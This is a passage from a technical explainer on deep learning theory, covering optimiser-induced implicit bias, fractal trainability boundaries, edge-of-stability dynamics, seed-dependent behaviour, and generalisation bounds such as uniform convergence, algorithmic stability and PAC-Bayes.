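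Their main experiment uses Shampoo, an optimiser that accounts for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They trained small networks with one hidden layer on three versions of MNIST in sequence, each with the pixels in a different order. They tuned SGD, AdamW and Shampoo separately, started all three from the same weights, and repeated the comparison with ten seeds. After the third task, the networks trained with Shampoo had the best average accuracy across the three tasks, because they had lost less accuracy on the earlier ones. Their hidden-unit outputs also occupied fewer dimensions.

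In a second experiment, networks learned two digits at a time. Those trained with Adam ended up accurate only on the last pair, while those trained with Shampoo kept some accuracy on earlier pairs. Lowering Adam's learning rate did not fix the problem.

This is good evidence that optimisers can differ in more than speed, but the networks are tiny, and Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a new method. Their explanation, that Shampoo avoids wasteful movements that spread information over more dimensions, is an unproven intuition. The result concerns what happens when training continues on new data, so testing accuracy after the first task wouldn't reveal it.

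Pascanu and colleagues discuss the objection that changing the parameterisation can achieve the same thing as changing the optimiser. They agree, and their own example of a sparse optimiser comes from an existing method that replaces each weight with a power of another number. They get the same effect by multiplying each weight's gradient by a power of the weight's size, so that small weights hardly move. The squared weights above work in almost the same way, since with a tiny α they amount to a learning rate proportional to |βᵢ|. They see the advantage of changing the optimiser as practical, because an engineer who fine-tunes a large existing model can't easily change its architecture but can choose how to train it.

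Another objection is that people should let the data decide rather than build in such preferences by hand. Pascanu and colleagues answer that every training procedure already has biases, whether or not anyone chose them. The line β₁ + 2β₂ = 2 supports their answer. One example can't determine two weights, so something other than the data must determine where on the line training ends.

### A bias has to match the problem

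A bias towards sparse solutions can fail even when the truth is sparse. Suppose the truth in the example is (2, 0), so only the first input variable matters. With one training example, the bias towards a small sum of absolute values leads to the fit (0, 1), which uses only the second variable and is wrong by 2 on the input (1, 0). On the same input, the fit with the smallest Euclidean norm is wrong by 1.6, and Adam's by 1.33.

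In *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, Varma and Hassibi (2025) ask which bias gives the lowest error on new inputs. They consider linear models with more weights than training examples, and fits that minimise some convex function of the weights. This covers many training procedures, because mirror descent, a generalisation of gradient descent, ends at the fit that minimises the suitable convex function the engineer chooses for it.

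The best choice of norm to minimise depends on the true weights and the noise in the labels. When 30 per cent of the true weights were nonzero and the noise was low, minimising the sum of absolute values beat minimising the Euclidean norm for some sample sizes. With more noise it did much worse, because fitting noisy labels exactly can put the noise into a few large weights. When every true weight was +1 or −1, minimising the Euclidean norm gave better results than minimising the largest absolute weight, even at the lower noise level. Minimising the largest absolute weight seems the natural choice for such weights, and it recovers them from enough examples when there is no noise.

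If the true weights follow a bell curve and the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, the smallest Euclidean norm is optimal within the family that Varma and Hassibi consider. Let δ be the number of examples divided by the number of weights, and σ² the variance of the noise. With true weights of variance 1, the expected squared error is then

σ²/(1 − δ) + (1 − δ).

The first term is the error from fitting the noise, and the second is the error from having too few examples. With half as many examples as weights and σ = 0.7, the total is 1.48, compared with 1.49 for a predictor that ignores the data and always outputs zero. The best bias in the family is almost useless here because any method that fits these labels exactly also fits their noise.

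For deep networks, the best bias has to be found by experiment. Varma and Hassibi reproduce an earlier experiment in which Azizan and co-workers trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 with several versions of mirror descent. The version that favours sparse weights generalised worse than ordinary SGD. The version that generalised best minimised the sum of the tenth powers of the weights, which keeps the largest weights small, and no theory had predicted that it would do best.

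## How much do settings and seeds change the result in practice?

No formula predicts which solution a deep network will reach with a given seed and settings, so researchers train many networks and compare them. Some experiments change the settings until training breaks down, while others change only the seed.

### The boundary between converging and diverging

For the two-weight network, an exact formula gives the largest learning rate that works from almost any starting point. In *The boundary of neural network trainability is fractal*, Sohl-Dickstein (2024) looked for the corresponding limit in a network with 272 weights and found a boundary too intricate for such a formula to describe.

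His network has 16 inputs, one hidden layer of 16 units and a separate learning rate for each of its two layers of weights. He drew the starting weights, the 272 training inputs and their labels at random once, then used the same ones in every run. For each point on a grid, with one learning rate on each axis, he trained the network for 500 or sometimes 1,000 steps of gradient descent. He coloured the point blue if the run converged and red if it diverged. Each image has 4,096 × 4,096 points, so it took almost 17 million training runs.

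He then zoomed in on the boundary between blue and red in about 50 images, doubling the magnification each time. A smooth boundary soon looks like a straight line under magnification, but this one kept showing new detail over more than ten powers of ten, until 64-bit rounding errors obscured it. Near the boundary, changing the tenth digit of a learning rate can therefore determine whether training succeeds or fails.

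The fractal dimension D measures how jagged such a boundary is. It is 1 for a smooth curve and approaches 2 for one so convoluted that it nearly fills the plane. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos* (2025), which studies similar boundaries in transformers, Sohl-Dickstein's values range from 1.17 to 1.98. If an engineer knows the boundary's location and the learning rates only to within a small error ε, the settings too close to the boundary to classify cover an area roughly proportional to ε^(2 − D). Reducing ε tenfold removes 90 per cent of these settings when D is 1, but less than 5 per cent when D is 1.98.

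A simple rule, such as keeping the product of two settings below some number, corresponds to a smooth curve through the grid, so it misclassifies some settings near a fractal boundary whatever the number is. An engineer can avoid the problem by staying far from the boundary, but that may reduce performance. Sohl-Dickstein notes that the best settings are typically near the edge of instability.

The boundary was also fractal when he used ReLU units, removed the nonlinear step, trained on small batches, or trained on a single example. It was still fractal when he varied the average starting weight and a shared learning rate instead of two learning rates. *Complex fractal trainability boundary can arise from trivial non-convexity* (2024) finds that even a simple loss with a cosine ripple has a fractal boundary once the ripple is large enough to make the loss non-convex.

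Some parts of the boundary are smooth. If the first layer's learning rate is tiny, only the output weights train, so the problem becomes linear regression, whose exact behaviour is known. Sohl-Dickstein also chose by hand which regions to magnify, so his images don't show how much of the boundary is jagged.

His test for convergence was also weak. According to *Mapping the Edge of Chaos*, he scaled the loss to start at 1 and counted a run as converged if its last 20 losses averaged below 1, so a blue point can be a network that has learned almost nothing. The maps show which settings keep training from diverging, a much weaker condition than reaching the fitting set.

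### Training at the edge of stability

Many classical proofs assume that sharpness stays below 2/η, the threshold for a stable minimum, throughout training, but in real networks it usually doesn't.

*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical run of training a vision transformer on part of CIFAR10. The learning rate was 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose steadily and reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to swing back and forth in the direction of greatest curvature, farther at each step, and the loss went up. But training did not diverge. The sharpness suddenly fell below 200, the swings died down, and the cycle began again. Over the long run the loss kept falling.

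Researchers call this behaviour the edge of stability. If the learning rate drops during training, the sharpness starts to rise again at once and stops only at the new, higher threshold, as *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* reports. Nobody has explained why the sharpness tends to rise in the first place, but Damian and co-workers explained in 2023 why it comes back down. Suppose the weights are at a distance x from their average position w̄, in the direction u of greatest curvature. The gradient there is approximately

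∇L(w̄) + x·S·u + ½x²·∇S,

where S is the sharpness at w̄ and ∇S is the direction in which it rises fastest. The middle term changes sign whenever x does, so it produces the swings and averages out over time. The last term contains x², so it has the same sign on both sides. Each step therefore also pushes the weights towards lower sharpness, and larger swings push harder. In the two-weight network, this push appears as the factor 1 − η²e² that moves a² − b² towards zero.

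The individual swings are often chaotic, so Cohen and colleagues predict the average path instead. Their "central flow" is a smooth curve that follows gradient flow until the sharpness reaches 2/η. If the weights swing in only one direction, it then follows

dw/dt = −η·(∇L + ½σ²·∇S),

where σ² is the average squared size of the swings. Exactly one value of σ² keeps the sharpness at 2/η, so nobody has to fit it to the data:

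σ² = −2(∇S·∇L)/‖∇S‖².

With this value, the flow removes the part of each step that would raise the sharpness. Suppose ∇L is (−3, −1) and ∇S is (0, 1). Then σ² is 2, and the flow moves in the direction (3, 0) instead of (3, 1). The loss falls at the rate 9η instead of 10η. The learning rate thus sets the speed of training and also limits which region of parameter space the run can pass through.

### How well the central flow predicts real runs

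Cohen and colleagues compared the flow with gradient descent on six kinds of small network, including convolutional networks and transformers. The image networks trained on part of CIFAR10 and the others on an artificial sorting task. The real weights generally stayed close to the flow, and much closer to it than to gradient flow. The flow also predicted the smoothed loss curve, the average size of the swings and the network's outputs. A version for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, was slightly less accurate.

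The loss provably never rises along the gradient flow. Experiments show that real training stays close to the flow, but there is no proof of this, and there are exceptions. The match gets worse as the learning rate grows, is often poor for networks with ReLU units, and is less accurate for cross-entropy than for squared error. With a very large learning rate, a real run sometimes diverges halfway through training, which never happens under the flow. An engineer therefore can't use the flow to determine which side of the trainability boundary a setting is on.

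The theory covers full-batch training without momentum, but most practical training uses small batches. Computing the flow takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could test it only on small networks, although they expect it to hold for larger ones. Even where the flow is accurate, it describes how the learning rate limits sharpness but not how that limit affects what the network learns.

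### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two training runs can produce different networks that both do well on the usual test, which measures error on new data from the same source as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on this test. This is a problem when those models behave differently on other inputs.

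D'Amour and colleagues give the example of an epidemic model with two parameters, the daily infection rate β and the average number of days D a person stays infectious. At first the number of infections grows at the rate β − 1/D, so early data determine only this difference. The values β = 1.3 and D = 1 give a growth rate of 0.3 per day, and so do β = 0.4 and D = 10. But at the peak of the epidemic, about 3 per cent of the population is infected in the first case and about 40 per cent in the second. When they fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended on the starting value of D.

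"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" found the same kind of ambiguity in deep networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of the image classifier ResNet-50 on the ImageNet photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned a larger model, BiT, on ImageNet 30 times with different seeds and kinds of random start. BiT had already been trained on another huge set of images. They tested every network on ordinary ImageNet images, on distorted copies, and on ObjectNet, which contains photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between networks in brackets.

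| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The 50 ResNets were almost equally accurate on ordinary images, but the spread in their accuracy was more than twenty times as large on pixelated images. A network one standard deviation below average got about 17 per cent of the pixelated images right, and one that far above average got about 22 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images was a poor predictor of accuracy on pixelated ones, so choosing the network with the best validation score would not have helped much.

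The seed mattered much less for changes in brightness and for ObjectNet accuracy. So whether a procedure is reliable across seeds depends on which inputs matter, as does the set of good solutions. Models with similar accuracy can also disagree about individual images. Two of the ResNets gave different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet images and 51 per cent of ObjectNet images.

D'Amour and colleagues found a similar effect in BERT, an early language model with 340 million parameters. They trained it from scratch with five seeds, then fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. The scores from all 100 fine-tuned models correlated with human judgements at between 0.87 and 0.90. To look for stereotypes, the team tested whether each model rated a sentence about a profession, such as doctor, as more similar to the same sentence about a woman or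 about a man. The correlation between these ratings and the share of women in each profession was about 0.3 for some models and 0.7 for others, so models that were nearly equal at their task relied on gender to very different degrees.

### Abilities that appear for some seeds and not for others

In these experiments, the seed changed how well a network did. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where the seed determines whether a language model acquires an ability at all.

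In one experiment, researchers trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. English speakers move the main auxiliary verb to the front, so "the unicorn that can sing does move" becomes "does the unicorn that can sing move?" A network could instead learn to move whichever auxiliary comes first, which produces "can the unicorn that sing does move?" Both rules fit all the training questions but gave different answers on the test sentences, so a network that always used the correct rule scored 100 per cent and one that always moved the first auxiliary scored zero.

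The team trained 80 networks with different seeds for each combination of network size and training data. The other training sentences varied in structure, and some structures favoured the correct rule. When 90 per cent of these sentences favoured the correct rule, most six-layer networks scored 100 per cent, but some scored zero. Three-layer networks trained on the same data mostly scored around 70 per cent, because they applied neither rule consistently. An average of 70 per cent could therefore come from 80 similarly unreliable networks, or from 56 perfect networks and 24 that always use the wrong rule. Even when all the other training sentences favoured the correct rule, some seeds led to the wrong one.

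A second experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing language model with about half a billion parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so the team replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights and continued training all the weights. The training data mixed news text with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. With 5 per cent MMLU data, most models scored close to zero because they didn't answer in the required format. With 10 per cent, the models split into one group near zero and another at 25 per cent or more. With more than 20 per cent, every model scored around 25 per cent or higher.

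Guessing among four options gives 25 per cent accuracy, so the two groups differed mainly in their ability to answer in the right format. The experiment also started from a trained model, and the team chose the mixture so that the two kinds of data would compete. It therefore doesn't show how often full training runs of large models would split this way.

The models still formed separate groups when Zhao and colleagues measured their loss on the MMLU answers, which is a continuous measure, so the split was not an artefact of counting answers as right or wrong. But the distribution of training loss across the 80 seeds had a single smooth peak, so an engineer watching the loss during training could not have told that the models fell into two groups.

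### Gradual changes that look like sudden jumps

These results bear on a debate about "emergent" abilities, which seem to appear suddenly once language models reach a certain size. One view is that smaller models can't learn the ability, and another is that the jump comes from how researchers score the answers. Zhao and colleagues argue that the jump can be real for each model even though the probability that a model acquires the ability changes gradually with size.

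Suppose that successful models score 90 per cent and failed ones score zero, and that the chance of success is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 18 to 36, 54 and 72 per cent, but the most common score jumps from zero to 90 between the second and third sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size could see a jump anywhere, or see the ability appear and then disappear.

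Zhao and colleagues observed this pattern in transformers that learned to add numbers. They trained 200 networks of each size on numbers with up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. Some networks succeeded with only three layers, or two attention heads per layer, but most succeeded only at larger sizes. As size increased beyond that minimum, the share of successful runs rose gradually, while the most common score jumped.

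Showing that a setting is reliable requires training with many seeds. If one seed in ten leads to failure, three runs will all succeed 73 per cent of the time. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure takes 29 runs, or about 300 if only one seed in a hundred fails. Doing that many runs is practical for a small transformer but too expensive for a large language model, and most studies of how performance changes with size report a single run at each size.

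According to Zhao and colleagues, Dodge and co-workers found in 2020 that the starting weights and the order of the data contribute about equally to the variation between runs when people fine-tune language models. Reinforcement learning complicates this further because the model learns from rewards for its own outputs, so the data change as the model does. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, lists as an open question how far a model's behaviour in new situations depends on its random starting weights.

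### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

Settings are easier to control than seeds because an engineer can choose them and can sometimes calculate how they should change with the size of the network. Suppose a network's output is the sum of m hidden units, each with value 1 and multiplied by its own output weight. One gradient step on half the squared error, with learning rate η, changes each output weight by η times the error, so it changes the output by ηm times the error. With m = 100 and η = 0.005, each step halves the error. With m = 10,000 and the same learning rate, each step moves the output by 50 times the error, which overshoots the target and makes the error 49 times larger. Dividing the learning rate by 100 makes each step halve the error again.

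The other layers and the starting weights need their own corrections. The maximal update parametrisation, or μP, is a set of such scaling rules. It keeps the change in a network's features during one step about the same size at any width, so the features still change in very wide networks, unlike in the lazy regime.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) uses these rules to tune large models with less compute. An engineer tries many settings on a small version of the model, then uses the best ones in the large model without further tuning. The paper derives the rules for Adam as well as SGD, and reports that settings chosen this way were nearly optimal for the large model in machine translation, language-model training and image classification.

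This is consistent with the fractal maps, because the method only needs to find a region of good settings, and that region can stay in roughly the same place as the network grows even if its boundary is jagged. But the rules for width leave open how to scale with depth. To keep very deep networks stable, engineers have to shrink each layer's contribution in proportion to either 1/depth or 1/√depth. Simon and colleagues note that transformers scaled in these two ways end at qualitatively different solutions, and that it isn't clear which is more important to study. A nearly optimal learning rate also doesn't make a model behave well on unfamiliar inputs. The ResNets and BERT models of D'Amour and colleagues were all well trained by the usual standard, but they didn't all behave well on such inputs.

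### A mechanics of learning

The loss of a large language model is also predictable. It falls smoothly as the model and the amount of computation grow, roughly following a power law. With an exponent of −0.05, for instance, ten times as much computation would lower the loss by about 11 per cent. Engineers measure this "scaling law" on small models and use it to plan much larger training runs.

Simon and colleagues see scaling laws, μP and the edge of stability as early parts of a scientific theory they call "learning mechanics". They compare it to the physics of gases, which predicts pressure and temperature without following individual molecules. Learning mechanics would describe averages and other summary quantities of training. Researchers would test its predictions with experiments and state where it stops working, but they would not try to prove worst-case bounds. One goal is to give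 AI safety work a rigorous foundation.

An accurate prediction of the average can be useful even without a proof, while many of the worst-case guarantees for deep networks require unrealistically large numbers of units or examples. For networks that stay close to linear in their parameters, Simon and colleagues report that theory accurately predicts the expected error on new inputs. For deep linear networks, theory predicts the order in which the network learns the parts of a task. Central flows predict the sharpness and smoothed loss of small networks, and scaling laws predict the loss of large ones.

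Few of these quantities describe the behaviour a guarantee would cover. A guarantee might have to show that a medical model works with a new type of camera, or that a language model follows the right rule on sentences unlike those in its training data. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the loss was similar for all the seeds but the models' behaviour differed, so even a perfect prediction of the loss would not have shown which models had learned to answer the questions.

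The comparison with gases also depends on how variation changes with size. Gas pressure is steady because the random movements of a huge number of molecules nearly cancel out, but differences between seeds don't always cancel out in a larger network. With 10 per cent MMLU data, copies of the half-billion-parameter Qwen model split into two groups, while every copy of the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored around 25 per cent or higher. In the grammar experiment, however, the six-layer networks split while the three-layer networks behaved alike.

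A theory of summary quantities could still support a guarantee if it predicted the share of seeds that end in each group. That share is the failure probability δ in the definition of a reliable setting. At present, researchers can estimate it only by training many networks and counting how many end in each group.

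## Can generalisation be proved for an algorithm when not every fitting solution is good?

The simplest proofs of generalisation don't depend on the training algorithm. They show that, with high probability over the draw of the data, the gap between L(θ) and R(θ) is small for every θ in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Any method that minimises the training loss then finds a model nearly as good as the best in the class, whichever optimiser, learning rate and seed it uses.

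*Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues, 2010) explains that in classification and regression, a class is learnable for every possible data source only if uniform convergence holds. Large networks don't meet this condition at realistic sample sizes, because some solutions that fit the training data do badly on new inputs. A proof that these networks generalise therefore has to use knowledge of the data source, the training algorithm or both.

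### A convex problem with a bad minimiser

Convexity makes the training loss easier to minimise, but the minimiser can still be a bad solution. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a problem that shows this with only four weights. The weight vector w may have length at most 1. Each training example is a list α of four zeros and ones, drawn by fair coin flips, and its loss is √(Σ αᵢwᵢ²). An example penalises only the weights whose entries in α are 1. The best solution is w = 0, which has zero loss on every example.

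Suppose the training data are the two examples 1010 and 0110. Neither penalises the fourth weight, so (0, 0, 0, 1) also has zero training loss. But half of all new examples penalise that weight, so the expected loss of this solution is ½. With two examples and four weights, the chance that at least one weight is unpenalised is 68 per cent. With n examples, an unpenalised weight is similarly likely if there are about 2ⁿ weights. With infinitely many weights, there is always an unpenalised one, however large n is.

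So far w = 0 is also a minimiser, and an algorithm that starts there will stay there. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues rule this out by adding 0.01·Σ 2⁻ⁱ(wᵢ − 1)² to the loss, which slightly favours weights near 1. Now (0, 0, 0, 1) is the only minimiser. Its training loss is 0.00875, compared with 0.00938 for w = 0, but its expected loss is 0.509, compared with 0.009. An exact solver would therefore return the solution with the much higher expected loss, while a solver that stopped within 0.001 of the minimum training loss could return w = 0.

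Adding a penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², solves the problem. With λ = 0.1, the minimiser's fourth weight shrinks to about 0.012, and its expected loss, not counting the penalty, falls to about 0.016. Uniform convergence still fails because the class still contains (0, 0, 0, 1), whose training loss is ½ below its expected loss, but the algorithm no longer returns that point.

### Stability: changing one example

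Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use stability to explain the effect of the penalty. An algorithm is γ-stable if replacing any one training example changes the trained model's loss on any input by at most γ. Suppose we replace a training example z with a fresh one and train again. z is now a new input for the retrained model, but by stability the model's loss on z is within γ of the original model's. Averaged over the draw of the data, the loss on new inputs is therefore at most γ above the training loss.

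For a convex loss whose slope is at most G, replacing one of n examples changes the average loss only slightly. The penalty makes the loss curve upwards in every direction, so the minimiser moves by at most 4G/(λn), where G now includes the slope of the penalty. The loss changes by at most G times that distance, which gives γ = 4G²/(λn). Choosing λ of order 1/√n balances γ against the bias from the penalty and gives a total error of order 1/√n, regardless of the number of weights.

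Hardt, Recht and Singer applied the same idea to SGD in *Train faster, generalize better* (2016). Imagine two runs with the same seed on datasets that differ in one example. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small enough, a step on a shared example never moves the two runs further apart. SGD draws the differing example with probability 1/n, and a step on it adds at most 2ηG to the distance. Adding up the steps gives

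γ ≤ (2G²/n)·(η₁ + η₂ + … + η_T),

where η_t is the learning rate at step t. With 60,000 examples, G = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01, one pass through the data gives a bound of 0.02. Fifty passes give 1, which guarantees nothing for a loss between 0 and 1. Doubling the learning rate weakens the bound as much as doubling the number of steps.

For non-convex losses, even a step on a shared example can move the runs further apart. For this case, Hardt, Recht and Singer require the learning rate to shrink like c/t, and their bound grows like T^(βc/(βc + 1))/n, where β limits how fast the gradient can change. The bound grows like √T/n when βc = 1 and like T^0.9/n, almost proportionally to T, when βc = 9.

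These bounds hold on average over training sets, and the versions that hold with high probability used to be much weaker. With γ = 0.02, n = 60,000 and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the classical formula bounds the gap at about 10, ignoring constants, even though the loss can't exceed 1. *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrak, 2018) lowered this to about 0.3. Later work reduced it to about γ + 1/√n, or 0.024 here, ignoring constants and logarithms. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) proved that this last bound can't be improved in general.

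Stability in this strong sense must hold for every dataset, including one with random labels, which is a serious obstacle for networks. If the settings let a network fit random labels for ten classes perfectly, γ for the error rate must be at least about 0.9, because the network is still wrong on 90 per cent of new inputs. The same settings may work well on correct labels, but proving that would require a kind of stability that depends on the data.

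### SGD and full gradient descent

One-pass SGD uses each training example once, so each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of R, not just of the training loss. On convex problems with bounded slopes, n steps with a learning rate of order 1/√n give an excess error of order 1/√n, whatever the number of weights. To come within ε of the best solution's error, SGD needs about 1/ε² examples, or 10,000 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constants.

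Minimising the training loss can take far more examples. In *Generalization of ERM in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Feldman (2016) constructs convex problems with d weights in which, for any number of examples up to d/6, some exact minimiser is probably bad. With 60,000 weights and 10,000 examples, there is more than a 50% chance that some minimiser's expected loss exceeds the best possible by ¼. The examples again miss something, but Feldman uses 2^(d/6) directions in weight space instead of the d weights themselves, so far fewer weights are enough.

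If the loss can be arbitrarily steep, a solution that fits the training data can be bad even with only two weights. Feldman spaces m directions evenly around a circle. Each example adds a steep ramp to the loss at the circle's edge in a random subset of these directions, half of them on average. With 20 examples and about a million directions, the examples probably miss at least one direction, and the point where it meets the circle has zero training loss but an expected loss of ½. Since m can be arbitrarily large, no fixed number of examples guarantees that every fitting solution is good in all such problems. Yet other algorithms get within ε of the lowest expected loss with roughly 1/ε² examples.

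Feldman's problems also have good minimisers, including zero, which a sensible algorithm might still find. But *All ERMs Can Fail in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Burla and Livni, 2026) constructs a convex problem with 6n weights, where n is the number of training examples, in which every solution whose training loss is within order n^(−3/2) of the minimum is bad with probability at least ½. For 10,000 examples, that margin is about one in a million. Guess and Check with a threshold this strict would fail on such a problem, while SGD succeeds. Burla and Livni note that they prove only that such problems exist, not that they are typical of convex problems.

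Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, showed that full-batch gradient descent can go wrong too, and much earlier than at the exact minimum. We can follow a simplified version of their construction with the same four weights and the training examples 1010 and 0110. The loss of each example has three parts:

- a penalty Σ αᵢwᵢ², as before but without the square root;
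- a tiny push, upwards on weights where αᵢ = 0 and n times as strongly downwards where αᵢ = 1;
- the largest of the weights, or zero if none is positive.

Averaged over the two examples, the push lowers the first three weights and raises the fourth. After one step from zero, only the fourth weight is positive, so the third part of the loss has a slope of 1 in that weight alone. The next step moves the fourth weight to about −η. No training example penalises it at that value, so the penalties don't bring it back.

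With more unseen weights, gradient descent does this to one of them per step. After 10,000 steps with η = 0.01, 10,000 unseen weights are each at about −0.01, so w has length 1 and an expected loss of ½. Gradient descent uses an average over all the data, which in effect reveals the weights the data missed, whereas one-pass SGD never computes that average.

The full theory gives gradient descent an excess error of at most order

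η√T + 1/(ηT) + ηT/n.

The middle term is the optimisation error, and the other two come from a stability bound by Bassily and co-workers. Amir and colleagues proved that the first term is unavoidable. Keeping the first two terms below ε requires T to be at least of order 1/ε⁴. For ε = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, that means 100 million steps, each using all the examples, with a learning rate of about 10⁻⁶, compared with 10,000 single-example steps for SGD. Adding a penalty on large weights doesn't improve the rate for the standard method they analysed.

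Their construction needs more than 2ⁿ weights, which is far too many for any realistic n, but Burla and Livni report that Livni later obtained a lower bound with a number of weights proportional to n. They show that training for too long also does harm, with an error of at least order √(ηT/n^1.5) on some problems. In the case with 10,000 examples, ηT is 100 and this lower bound is of order 0.01, but it would rise to order 1 if training continued until ηT reached a million.

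### Keeping only the networks that training returns

An obvious way to repair a uniform convergence bound is to shrink the class of solutions it covers. Many bounds for networks cover only weights of limited size, or weights close to their starting values, because training tends to end there. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested bounds of this kind on MNIST with networks five layers deep and 1,024 units wide. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell like n^(−0.43), but the bounds rose like n^0.68 because the weights moved further from their starting values. Ten times as much data cut the error by a factor of 2.7 and made the bounds almost five times larger. These results used batches of one example, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

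Nagarajan and Kolter then shrink the class as far as possible. They set aside a fraction δ of unlikely datasets and keep only the classifiers that the algorithm returns on the rest. The tightest uniform bound is the largest gap between R and L over every pairing of these classifiers with the remaining datasets. They prove that even this bound can be almost useless for an algorithm that generalises well.

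Their example is a linear classifier. Each input has a short signal part, 2y·u, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and the vector u has length 1/√n. The other D coordinates are noise with a total variance of 32. The algorithm starts with all weights at zero and takes one gradient step. The signal weights are then 2n·u, and the noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

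Take n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. A positive value of y times the output means a correct answer, and it has these two contributions:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Typical total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 4 | 0, give or take 1 | 4 |
| Training | 4 | 32, give or take 1 | 36 |
| Training, with the noise reversed | 4 | −32, give or take 1 | −28 |

The classifier misclassifies about 4 in 100,000 new inputs. But if we reverse the sign of the noise in each training example, it gets all of them wrong, because its weights contain a copy of that noise.

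The noise is symmetric, so the reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original. If we set aside at most a quarter of all datasets, then at least half the time both a dataset and its reversed version remain. The uniform bound must then cover the classifier trained on the original dataset when it is evaluated on the reversed one, where its error is 100 per cent. The bound is therefore almost 1, although the real generalisation gap is 0.00004. We can't fix this by excluding the reversed dataset, because it is different for each classifier.

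Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The inputs lay on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and each input's label was the sphere it lay on. The test error fell steadily as they increased the training set from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. It had learned a boundary that was right almost everywhere but bent around the training points. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a simple rule plus many such tiny irregularities.

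### Replies to Nagarajan and Kolter

In the linear example, the classifier does much worse on the reversed training data than on new data. A safety guarantee needs to protect only against the opposite case, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on new data. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their argument doesn't rule out a one-sided bound, but they say existing techniques bound both sides and are hard to make one-sided. They also leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty on large weights.

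Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, propose applying uniform convergence to a simpler stand-in for the trained model. Let θ̂ be the trained model and q the stand-in. Then, on average over datasets,

R(θ̂) − L(θ̂) = [R(θ̂) − R(q)] + [R(q) − L(q)] + [L(q) − L(θ̂)].

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle bracket. In the linear example, we can let q be the classifier with its noise weights set to zero. It makes no errors on the training data or on new inputs, so the last two brackets are zero and the first is 0.00004. But we know the value of the first bracket only because we calculated the effect of the noise directly. Negrea and colleagues accept that uniform convergence explains part of the generalisation and that an analysis of the particular algorithm and source explains the rest. They carry out both parts for linear regression with more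 weights than examples, where the stand-in is the smallest-norm fit to the same data with the label noise removed.

Another reply, in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020), is to consider only predictors that fit the actual training data exactly and have a small norm. This excludes the reversed dataset, because the classifier doesn't fit it. The paper confirms that ordinary norm-based bounds fail in its regression problem, while this restricted version succeeds. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the result to general linear regression with normally distributed inputs, including cases of "benign overfitting", where a model fits noisy labels exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. The result applies to every exact fit with a sufficiently small norm, so training doesn't have to find the fit with the smallest norm. Nobody has comparable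 results for deep networks.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single trained model with a probability distribution over models. Before seeing the data, we choose a prior P over parameters. After training, we choose a second distribution Q, for instance by adding random noise to the trained weights. The bound charges for how far Q has moved from P, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), which is zero if the two are equal. In a standard version, for a loss between 0 and 1, the following holds for every Q at once with probability at least 1 − δ:

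R(Q) ≤ L(Q) + √[(KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ))/(2n)].

Here R(Q) and L(Q) are averages over networks drawn from Q. If Q is the prior restricted to a set that has probability p under P, the divergence is ln(1/p), which also appears in the bound for Guess and Check.

Suppose P is a bell curve with standard deviation σ in every weight, centred on the starting weights, and Q is the same curve centred on the trained weights. The divergence is the squared distance between the two centres divided by 2σ². If training moves the weights a distance of 10 and σ is 0.1, the divergence is 5,000. With 60,000 examples and δ = 0.01, the square-root term is 0.20, so noisy networks with a training error of 3 per cent have an error of at most about 23 per cent on new inputs.

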